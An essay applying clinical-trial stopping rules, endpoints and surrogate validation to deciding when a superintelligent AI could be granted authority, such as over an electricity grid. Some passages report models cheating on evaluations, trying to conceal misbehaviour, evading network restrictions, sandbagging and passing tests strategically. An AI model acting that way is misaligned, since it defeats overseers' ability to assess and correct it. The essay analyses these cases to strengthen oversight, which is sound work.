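# Clinical-trial stopping rules as a check on declaring superintelligence ready for authority

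## What a stopping rule is, and the decision it would govern

A stopping rule, written before the data arrive, specifies which results end a study and with what conclusion. Clinical trials use stopping rules because results build up while patients are still joining, and someone has to decide whether the early results are strong enough to act on. An independent group of experts, the data monitoring committee, usually reviews those results and recommends whether to continue. The same procedure might govern the decision whether to give a superintelligent AI system lasting power over something as important as a country's electricity supply. No government or company has yet fully faced that decision, but whoever makes it will have incomplete evidence and good reasons to want it settled early, and some versions of it would be irreversible.

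A stopping rule is written before a trial starts, so a team that decides what result is good enough only after seeing the data has no stopping rule. A trial may react to its own data, but according to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), the possible changes, their timing and the decision rules must be part of a design that regulators, doctors and patients can inspect before the study starts.

### How a trial reaches a verdict

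In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants at random to the new treatment or to a control group, which gets the usual care or a placebo. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a large difference in their outcomes is evidence that the treatment had an effect. The analysis starts from the null hypothesis, which is normally that the treatment makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often mistake it for the probability that the treatment is useless. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

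A statistically significant result can still be wrong. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which every participant in both groups had a 30% chance of success, so the null hypothesis was true. With 143 participants in each group, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, which gives a p-value of 0.042. Anyone who stopped the trial there would have announced an effect that did not exist, which is called a type I error, or false positive.

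The opposite mistake, a type II error or false negative, is to miss a real effect. Designers guard against it by enrolling enough people to give the trial adequate power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists. SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, needed 1,400 patients for a power of at least 80%, which still left up to one chance in five of missing an effect of that size. For a given number of participants, a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

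### Benefit, harm and futility

Trials stop early for three reasons, and Ciolino and colleagues describe a case of each. A Brazilian trial of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot from a blocked artery in the brain, stopped for benefit. The investigators planned to enrol 690 patients, with interim analyses (looks at the results before all the data are in) after a quarter, a half and three quarters of them had completed 90 days of follow-up. Stopping at the first look required a one-sided p-value below 0.0125. When 174 patients had reached 90 days, the p-value was 0.004, and the investigators ended enrolment on the advice of their monitoring board and steering committee. By then 221 patients had entered the trial, and the analysis of all of them showed almost the same effect as the interim one.

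The EARLY trial tested the drug atabecestat in people who had the first biological signs of Alzheimer's disease but no dementia. The investigators had planned to enrol 1,650 people but stopped the trial after enrolling 557, because some participants developed serious elevations of liver enzymes. The decision rested more on weighing risk against benefit than on a numerical threshold. Dosing stopped at once. The investigators then followed the participants for another six months off the drug and confirmed that it had also worsened cognition within three months of the first dose.

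A study is futile when it is unlikely to reach its goal even if it runs to the end. SHINE stopped for futility at its fourth interim analysis, after 1,151 patients had enrolled. Of the patients on intensive control, 20.5% had a favourable outcome, compared with 21.6% on standard care. The futility rule was nonbinding, so the trial could have continued if other evidence had justified it.

Group sequential trials have a limited number of planned looks at the data and a threshold for each. About 68% of published group sequential trials stopped before their planned end, according to a count cited in *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (2026).

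### Where the practice came from

The mathematics of stopping rules began in industrial quality control. During the Second World War Abraham Wald, a statistician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked out tests in which an inspector decides after each observation whether to accept, reject or keep sampling. The work proved useful enough that the US authorities restricted its circulation. Alan Turing developed a similar method at about the same time while breaking German ciphers. After the war the British statistician Peter Armitage brought these methods, known as sequential analysis, into medical research. In 1967 a committee under the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg, reporting to the advisory council of the US National Heart Institute on how to run large multi-hospital trials, recommended that outside experts monitor them. Stuart Pocock's work of 1977 gave trialists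 practical thresholds for stopping a trial after any of a small number of planned looks at the data. Wald's test is still in use, and *TITE-Safety* (2025) adapts it to rules that halt a trial when too many participants suffer toxic effects.

### Superintelligence and grants of authority

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A grant of authority gives an AI system standing power over consequential decisions, whether or not the grant can be revoked. A system holds authority if it sets every budget from now on, but not if it only performs a task such as drafting one budget for a minister to sign.

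Such a grant can involve two kinds of reliance, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes in a draft called *Types of handoff to AIs*. In a "trust handoff", people rely on a system not to do them serious harm, though it could. In a "decision handoff", the system makes the decisions, or a human formally approves them but in practice accepts whatever it recommends. The draft compares the second kind to choosing a chief executive. A candidate who never lies to the board and obeys every order might still have values or an appetite for risk that would take the organization somewhere the board never wanted to go. A readiness claim, the claim that an AI system is safe enough to receive a stated grant of authority, therefore has to cover both the system's trustworthiness and its fitness to decide, with separate evidence for each.

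Handing over power also differs from releasing a product. A carmaker that finds a fault can recall its cars. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) discuss recalls alongside the power of attorney, in which a person gives someone they name control of their affairs, in writing, within limits and with the right to take it back. They argue that when a decision cannot be reversed, meaningful control exists only before its consequences set in. Some releases cannot be reversed either, since a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall them. But publishing the weights does not by itself put the model in charge of anything.

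A grant of authority can also be formally revocable but impossible to revoke in practice. A reply to the essay *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that human competence declines unnoticed while AI systems perform well, because nothing exposes the loss and maintaining spare human skill looks like waste. If that is right, people can take authority back only while some of them still have the skills to do so.

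A stopping rule can govern the grant of authority only if somebody decides to make that grant. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's draft doubted that anyone will ever make a choice that feels clearly like handing off trust, and some evidence supports the doubt. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building the AI system of that name, says that many of its researchers let coding agents run without approvals so that long jobs would not stall, and that convenience, not deliberate allocation, set the limits of the agents' authority. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It also finds that humans still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. A stopping rule could therefore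 still apply to those decisions, but whoever writes it would have to define the grant precisely enough to catch one made in small steps.

### A worked example: the electricity grid

Suppose a country is considering whether to let a superintelligent system run its electricity grid. The system would decide which power stations run, how the power flows, and which districts lose power when supply runs short. The government first considers a revocable grant, under which human engineers stay on shift, keep up their training and can take back the controls. Later it considers an irrevocable grant, under which the control rooms close, the engineers leave, and only the system can change who operates the switches. The grid is a convenient example because people can count blackouts and agree that they are bad. It stands in for far wider powers, over an economy, an army or the design of the next AI systems,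 where the harm could be much greater and much harder to count.

Some plans for relying on AI would leave out the second grant. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* aims to have AI systems deal with the risks from powerful AI while humans keep their options open and make the longer-run choices about values. Forethought, a research group, considers the broader question of whether AIs should make most high-stakes decisions. One worry it addresses is lock-in, an arrangement that later generations cannot change.

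The table pairs the parts of a trial with their counterparts in the decision about AI. In the futility row, "alignment" means the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

| In a clinical trial | In a decision to empower AI | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis: the treatment makes no difference | The system is not safe enough for the stated grant | The engineers keep control unless evidence overturns this |
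| Type I error | Premature approval: accepting a false readiness claim | The country hands its grid to an unsafe system |
| Type II error | Undue delay: withholding authority from a system that is ready | The country endures blackouts that the system would have prevented |
| Stop for benefit | Grant authority | The system takes over the controls |
| Stop for harm | Withdraw the system | The engineers take the controls back |
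| Stop for futility | Abandon an alignment approach | Developers give up on one way of making the system safe and try another |
| Continue enrolment | Continue research while withholding authority | The system goes on with simulations and advice |

Some rows match better than others. A stop for benefit ends an experiment on volunteers and sends the data to a regulator, which decides separately whether to approve the treatment and can later withdraw approval. Granting authority over the grid exposes the whole population at once, so it resembles the regulator's approval more than the committee's recommendation. The harm row matches only under the revocable grant, because the second set of terms gives the engineers no equivalent of the EARLY investigators' power to halt the drug as soon as they judged it dangerous.

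There is also no obvious control group, since a country has one grid. Medical AI offers a partial substitute. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends a phase of "silent deployment", in which a system runs alongside the clinic's work before anyone sees its recommendations. A grid system could run alongside the engineers in the same way, allowing an hour-by-hour comparison of its choices with theirs. This would test the system's judgement, but not how it would behave once it controlled the grid.

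### How far anyone has proposed this

No published proposal seems to apply interim analyses with preset statistical boundaries to a grant of lasting authority to AI. Web and preprint searches in autumn 2026 found only related ideas, the closest of them in *Who Can Say No?*. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long a new system took to build, how long an independent review of it took, and a rule, fixed in advance, for what the review must complete before the next consequential step. They compare this to pre-registration in medicine, where researchers write down before a trial what counts as a pass. But they don't specify a series of analyses of accumulating data or a tolerable error rate, and they caution that their examples from other fields are illustrations, not evidence that the arrangements would work for AI.

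Other proposals set thresholds without the statistics. Under *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would suspend certain work whenever a model fails a set of safety evaluations and resume only after reaching specified safety thresholds. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would have a project halt at defined levels of risk. It would also require a safety case before each new stage of development, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that some companies have already written conditions for halting into their own policies. These schemes mostly govern whether to build or release a model, rather than what authority it should hold afterwards.

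Researchers have already applied these statistical methods to AI, but for decisions less serious than granting authority. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) uses a group sequential design with Pocock's thresholds to end a model's evaluation once there are enough data to judge its performance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) audits AI systems with anytime-valid tests, whose error rate holds however often one checks the results. Stopping a performance evaluation by mistake yields a wrong score, which can be corrected by testing again. On the grid, the same mistake would put an unready system in charge, and under the second grant nobody could remove it even if a later test exposed the mistake.

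In public debate, the comparison with medicine is usually looser. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that drug companies must run trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration, and that AI has no equivalent safeguard. This is an argument for independent testing, but it doesn't establish how much evidence would be enough, which a stopping rule has to specify before testing starts.

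## Choosing in advance what counts as ready

The people who write a stopping rule must first decide which result will determine the verdict. In a clinical trial, that result is the primary endpoint, a single outcome named in advance. A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, strokes, hospital stays and blood pressure, among other things. If the protocol (the trial's written plan) names death as the primary endpoint, the drug fails if it lowers blood pressure without reducing deaths. The other measurements are secondary endpoints, which may guide doctors or suggest the next study but do not determine the verdict of this one.

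Clinical researchers keep to one primary endpoint, or very few, because every extra outcome is another chance of a false positive. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test it on twelve unrelated outcomes with a 5% risk of a false positive on each. The probability that all twelve correctly show no effect is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54%, so there is about a 46% chance that at least one looks like a success. Outcomes in the same patients tend to be correlated, which usually lowers that chance, but it stays well above 5%.

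An AI developer could make the same mistake without being dishonest. If it ran twelve safety evaluations on a system meant for the electricity grid and decided afterwards which were most relevant, it would probably find good reasons to prefer the ones the system had passed.

### Registration, and how endpoints drift

Naming an endpoint achieves little if researchers can quietly change it. To prevent this, researchers enter the outcomes they plan to measure in a public, time-stamped trial register at the start, and anyone can later compare the entry with the published paper.

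*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. The 67 trials had 97 prespecified primary outcomes. The papers correctly reported 76% of these, but for 13 trials they left out at least one altogether. They also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. Of the 67 trials, 58 breached a reporting standard that all five journals endorsed. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23.

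Some of the journals disputed the whole approach, objecting in replies quoted in *COMPare* that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor or wrong, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans can be mistaken, but the reporting standard lets researchers change an outcome if they say so and give a reason. Goldacre and colleagues counted every openly declared change as correct in their audit. They also added two outcomes to their own study at the end and labelled them as additions.

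Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not judge motives in their audit, and a missing outcome may be due to carelessness. An earlier review they cite gives some reason to suspect more than carelessness. It covered 27 studies comparing planned with published outcomes. In the typical study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. Eight of the studies also examined the direction of the changes, which favoured statistically significant results in half the trials.

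Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after advance registration was introduced. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded all of them. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had registered, and only 2 reported such a benefit. But 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of the later trials as successes.

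A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of everything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin say theirs does not establish a cause. They could discount some other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials as in the earlier ones, so new drugs were not being compared with active treatments more often. Other explanations remain possible. Routine heart care had improved, which left less for a new drug to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials.

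Their tables suggest another possible explanation, which is that about half of the earlier trials had a measurement such as artery width, blood pressure or weight as the primary outcome, compared with only four of the later ones. But the gap remains when those trials are left out, with half of the remaining early trials showing a benefit, against one of the remaining 21 later ones. This suggests, but does not establish, that registration prevents false successes. There is strong evidence that trials change their endpoints even with registers in place.

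A readiness criterion for AI will need amending more often than a heart trial's protocol, because knowledge of these systems changes quickly. An amendment is defensible if the people making it publish it, with their reasons, before they see the results it will apply to. Otherwise nobody can tell whether they changed the criterion to improve it or to suit the results.

### The scoring rule

Whoever writes a criterion also has to say how to score the endpoint. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

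METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* cites a time horizon of at least 16 hours for a rival model, Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol is either somewhat less capable than that model or far more capable, depending on how METR counts the same attempts. If a government had decided to withhold authority from any system with a time horizon above 100 hours, the scoring rule alone would have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol was over the limit.

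METR had a standard rule before it saw the results, so it could not pick a convenient number. But it does not regard any of the three figures as robust. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR instead relied on other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

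A rule fixed in advance can specify which measurement will be used to judge readiness, but it can't ensure that the measurement is valid. A readiness criterion therefore needs to include "no valid measurement" as a possible result, and to state that authority stays where it is in that case.

The right scoring also depends on the claim being tested. If a model steals the answer to a programming task, it has failed at writing software. But in a test of whether the model could harm a computer network, the theft demonstrates a relevant ability, and scoring it as a failure understates the danger. If the claim is that the system is trustworthy enough to control a power grid, cheating is evidence against that claim, however well the system performs otherwise.

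### The heart drugs that passed the wrong test

People can fix a criterion in advance, score it precisely and still measure the wrong thing. Medicine's best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST.

Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and these patients are more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the standard explanation, a plausible one, that extra beats can leave the heart too little time to fill and can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. So it seemed that a drug that suppressed the beats would save lives. Extra beats were a convenient surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome that matters because it can be observed sooner or more easily. A portable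 recorder can count them within a day, while a difference in deaths may take thousands of patients and many months to appear.

Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. By 1989 they had also become extremely popular for suppressing benign extra beats, according to Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), and their makers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking them. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that drug company records on over 3,000 patients had given no indication of the danger to come.

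The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a trial to test whether suppressing the beats saved lives. The registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* lists a start date of June 1987, 27 hospitals and clinics, and a target of 4,400 patients. The trial included moricizine as well as encainide and flecainide. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those whose extra beats a drug suppressed went on to the comparison with placebo. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had passed this surrogate test. The investigators then assigned those patients at random to a drug or a placebo, without the patients or their doctors knowing which.

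*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 33 had died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 on the drugs and 22 on placebo, so the drugs multiplied the risk of dying by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The trial's safety monitoring board was surprised by these figures when it saw them on 11 April 1989, and the investigators dropped both drugs by the end of the month. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

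The investigators then tested moricizine in a second trial, with patients at higher risk. They stopped that trial early too, because patients had died of heart problems at an excessive rate in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit had become unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

Even for this famous trial, summaries differ on the primary endpoint. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) gives it as death from arrhythmia, while Kaplan and Irvin list it as cardiac death or arrest. The difference hardly matters here because the drugs did worse on every version, but it could have changed the conclusion of a trial with closer results.

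Company records on 3,000 patients had not revealed the harm, probably in part because people with heart disease often die of it. Without a placebo group, nobody could tell which deaths the drugs had caused. Commercial interest may also have played a part. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a rival account by the scholar Holman, who sees the episode as massive bias by the drugs' sponsors. Maloney says that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to provoke arrhythmias. Both explanations apply to AI. Logs of a system's trouble-free use also lack a comparison group, and its developer profits from any safety test the system can pass.

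Doctors may also have overreacted to CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the warning from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, without data on those patients. If that is right, we should be as careful in generalizing from a bad result as from a good one. For example, a system that failed on the grid might still be fit to run a railway timetable.

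### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989, the year the two drugs left the trial, the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He proposed four conditions for checking this, which became the standard. The table applies them to CAST and to a grid system. For the grid system, the "treatment" is the training meant to make it safe, the surrogate is its behaviour in tests, and the true outcome is its behaviour once it holds power.

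| Prentice's condition | Heart drugs in CAST | Safety training of a grid system |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | Met: the drugs suppressed extra beats | Testers can check this directly |
| The treatment affects the true outcome | Met, in the wrong direction: more patients died | Nobody can observe this until the system holds power |
| The surrogate predicts the true outcome | Met: patients with frequent extra beats were at greater risk of dying | Plausible, but there are no past cases at this level of authority |
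| The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment on the true outcome | Not met: the drugs also affected survival by another route | Not met if training also teaches the system to recognize tests |

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome, the condition is *P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*). In other words, once we know a patient's extra beats, knowing the treatment does not help us predict survival any better. In CAST the drugs suppressed the extra beats but more patients died, so the drugs must also have been doing something else. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and a blood supply that was still poor. Maloney describes how drugs of this kind can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm.

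CAST also shows that a sign can predict danger and still be a poor measure of whether a treatment has removed that danger. Extra beats were a warning sign in patients who had taken no drug, but the drugs removed the sign and left the danger. Safety training could do the same to an AI system. Suppose systems that lie in tests also tend to lie in use, and developers train a system until it stops lying in tests. It may have become honest, or it may have learned when lying gets caught, and the test results would look the same either way.

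Statisticians validate a surrogate with data from trials that recorded both the surrogate and the true outcome. The counterpart for AI would be a record of systems that people first tested and then trusted with real power. Small, revocable grants of authority could supply some of that record, but good behaviour with a little power is only a surrogate for good behaviour with a lot of it. An irrevocable grant would supply the evidence too late for anyone to act on it.

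### When the system recognizes the test

CAST was double-blind because people who know which treatment is being given can change the result. A patient who knows they are taking the new painkiller may report less pain, and a hopeful doctor may record more improvement. Deaths are much harder to influence this way, which is one reason trial researchers like them as an endpoint.

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A system with this ability is like a patient who knows which treatment they are getting, except that it could adjust everything the testers observe, not only what it reports. The heart patients' extra beats were a misleading sign, but the patients weren't trying to mislead anyone. A system that wanted control of the grid, and knew that passing the tests would get it, would have a reason to pass them whatever it planned to do afterwards.

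Current systems already show parts of this pattern. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the environment it was being tested in. OpenAI also reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* lists ways such awareness could undermine a test, including sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming to seem less capable. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a more serious case in which, between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Testers can no longer assume that a system is unaware of them, although none of this shows that a current system is behaving well in tests as part of a long-term plan.

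METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because a company that catches crude misconduct would probably catch worse. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to escape detection. Two inspectors could therefore agree that a system had committed no violations in a year of tests and still disagree about whether that was a good sign.

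Testers can partly avoid the problem by relying on evidence that is harder for a system to fake. METR favours close monitoring of the models a company uses internally. It also wants developers to avoid training against the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, because a model penalized for revealing bad intentions there might learn to stop writing them down. METR thinks outsiders need deep access to the developer's internal systems to establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and that testing the model before release is not enough. A readiness criterion based only on test scores would therefore not show whether a model has learned to do this.

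### Criteria already on the table

Several groups have proposed conditions for going ahead with very powerful AI. One way to assess such a condition is to ask whether two honest, competent people with the same evidence would agree that it had been met. Agreement isn't sufficient, because people can agree on a measurement that is the wrong test, as any two cardiologists could have agreed on the count of extra beats. But if the two would disagree, whoever chooses the judge in effect makes the decision.

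The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". Honest judges could easily disagree about whether the first condition had been met. They would need to know whether the consensus must include all AI researchers or only safety specialists, whether 70% agreement is enough or 95% is required, and how long the consensus must last. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, which they attribute to the rapid pace of change.

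Public support is easier to establish, because a referendum with a fixed question and required majority would produce a result both judges had to accept. But a referendum measures consent, and a country can consent to something dangerous. Expert consensus is also a surrogate, since many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide in good faith before a trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

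*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* relies on safety cases, which require developers to show that the risk is acceptably low, not just that they had found nothing wrong. The project's technical staff would present a safety case to its board at four checkpoints: before a model's main training begins, after it ends, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and whenever the model is to receive new permissions. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. The permissions checkpoint comes closest to a grant of authority, since new permissions could, in an extreme case, include control of a power grid.

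People could agree that the board had voted yes and still dispute whether it should have. The answer depends on what the safety case has to prove, and a numerical limit can narrow the dispute. In the proposal's example from nuclear regulation, reactor designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, so engineers who disagree about the calculation are still estimating the same quantity. The proposal would have the board set comparable limits for AI, perhaps with a stricter one for irreversible loss of control than for other harms. To show that a model meets them, the staff might rely on a thorough understanding of its inner workings or on mathematical proof. But the proposal concedes that complete safety cases are not yet possible for systems much more advanced than today's. Under its terms, a system that no one yet knows how to assess would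 have to wait, and the proposal concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft an agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence. They suggest that the conditions for ending the halt might include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. They say the details remain open to debate.

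The halt is defined far more precisely than the conditions for ending it. The agreement would prohibit training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two inspectors with the same records would rarely disagree about which rule applied to a run. But they could easily disagree about whether a "years-long" record meant three years or thirty, or whether a particular alignment problem had been solved or merely hidden. A clinical trial with this design would have an exact rule for stopping but only a general idea of what would show that the treatment worked. That may be sensible while nobody knows what a solution would look like. It also means that the most consequential decision in the agreement, what would justify ending the halt, would be made later, possibly under pressure from governments that want it to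 end.

All three proposals include criteria that honest judges could agree on, such as a vote or a count of operations, but these are weak evidence of whether a system would be safe in power. The criteria that do address safety depend heavily on opinion. CAST avoided this problem because death was both easy to count and the outcome that mattered. Whoever drafts the criteria for a grant of authority needs to find outcomes that come as close to that as possible.

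### A criterion for the grid

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a useful standard for drafting. They ask for a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a tested or previously used way of stopping the system. They also ask anyone claiming safety to state what would show the claim to be false. The following draft tries to meet that standard for the revocable grant, using illustrative figures.

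> The system may run the national grid for one year, with trained engineers on every shift, if it first passes a one-year pilot in one region. Each week of the pilot, a public draw decides whether the system or the engineers run the region. The primary endpoint is customer-hours without power, from any cause, counted by meters that the system cannot alter. The system passes if its weekly average is no more than *M* above the engineers' average. If data are missing for one of the system's weeks, that week counts the same as its worst week. Once a month, without notice, the engineers take back the controls, and they must succeed within five minutes every time. Whatever its average, the system fails if it falsifies or deletes a record, acts outside its written permissions or obstructs the engineers. The head of the grid regulator publishes this text before the first week and signs the verdict.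 Changes to the text require published reasons and apply only to later weeks. A change to the system restarts the pilot.

A thousand homes without power for two hours would add 2,000 customer-hours to the total, regardless of who calculated it. Counting outages from every cause avoids arguments about blame, and the weekly draw gives both sides the same chance of facing a storm. The draw also creates a control group, which a country with a single grid would otherwise lack. The misconduct rule prevents anyone from discarding an episode of cheating or hiding it in an average, which addresses the problem METR encountered.

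Honest judges could still disagree about whether the system had acted outside its permissions if those permissions were not carefully written. The weeks also affect each other, since a system that put off maintenance during its own weeks could leave the engineers to deal with the breakdowns. Longer turns would reduce that effect but leave fewer turns to compare. A separate calculation is needed to tell whether a year is long enough to reveal rare disasters.

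The surrogate problem also remains. The pilot tests how the system behaves while engineers are watching and can remove it. Those conditions continue under the revocable grant, so the pilot's results are relevant to it. Under the irrevocable grant the engineers would be gone, and no pilot that includes them can show how the system would act without them. Passing the pilot would therefore support only a year of supervised control.

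The draft also leaves *M* blank. People who have blackouts every day might accept a system that was occasionally worse than the engineers for what it could do in most weeks, but people who almost never lose power would have much less to gain. Choosing *M* requires deciding how bad it would be to trust the system wrongly and how bad it would be to reject it.

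## Weighing premature approval against delay

Most trials accept a 5% chance of a false positive, but that number doesn't come from probability theory. The statistician Ronald Fisher recommended it in the 1920s as a convenient cut-off, and researchers kept using it. Drug regulators commonly use 2.5%, because they worry only about errors in the drug's favour. Neither figure depends on how serious an error would be.

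Decision theory sets the threshold for approval by comparing the harms of the two errors. Suppose the people judging an AI system think there is a probability *p* that it is unsafe. Let *A* be the harm from approving an unsafe system and *D* the harm from delaying a safe one. The expected harm is *pA* if they approve and (1 − *p*)*D* if they withhold authority. Approval is the better choice when *p* is below *D*/(*A* + *D*), so a 5% limit on *p* is right only if premature approval is 19 times as bad as undue delay.

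The two grants of authority over the electricity grid would therefore need different limits, even if the evidence about the system were identical. Suppose an unsafe system would cause 10 million extra customer-hours of blackouts a year, and a safe one would prevent 2 million. Under the revocable grant, the engineers take the controls back after a bad year, so the government should approve if *p* is below 2/12, or about 17%. If the grant is irrevocable and the bad years continue for 50 years, the limit falls to 2/502, or 0.4%.

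### From losses to an error rate

A test's type I error rate is the share of unsafe systems that pass, which is different from the probability that a particular system is unsafe. Designers can also derive this error rate from the losses. Suppose half of all candidate systems are safe, and safe systems score on average three standard errors higher than unsafe ones (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in a score). A pass mark 1.5 + ln(*A*/*D*)/3 standard errors above the average unsafe score then minimizes the expected loss. The table gives the resulting error rates.

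| Cost of premature approval, relative to undue delay | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 23% | 1% |
| Equal | 7% | 7% |
| 19 times | 0.7% | 30% |
| 1,000 times | 0.007% | 79% |

In the third row, a system that only just passes has a 5% chance of being unsafe, which matches the earlier limit. The error rate is lower than 5% because few unsafe systems score that high. In the last row, the test rejects almost four in five safe systems. Anyone who thinks premature approval is that much worse than delay needs a more informative test as well as a higher pass mark.

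Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to U.S. drug approval. They used national data on disease burden to estimate the relative harm of the two errors, then looked for the threshold with the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which they modeled as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best threshold was 27.9%, about eleven times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was stricter than 2.5%. The thresholds differ because a dying patient with no other treatment has less to lose from a useless drug and more to lose from missing a good one.

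How often each error occurs depends on more than the threshold. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) also lists the choice of patients, control group, primary endpoint, sample size and follow-up period. A regulator could therefore announce a strict error rate for AI and undo much of its effect by choosing an easy endpoint.

### The people outside the trial

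In 1963 the statisticians Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton separately proposed choosing a trial's length to do the most good for everyone it would affect, including patients outside the trial. Their models assume that a known number of people, *N*, called the patient horizon, will need treatment. Investigators give each of two treatments to *n* people, and everyone else then gets the treatment that did better. A longer trial gives the worse treatment to more participants but makes it less likely that everyone else will get it too. Colton considered trials of a fixed size, while Anscombe let investigators decide after each pair of patients whether to stop.

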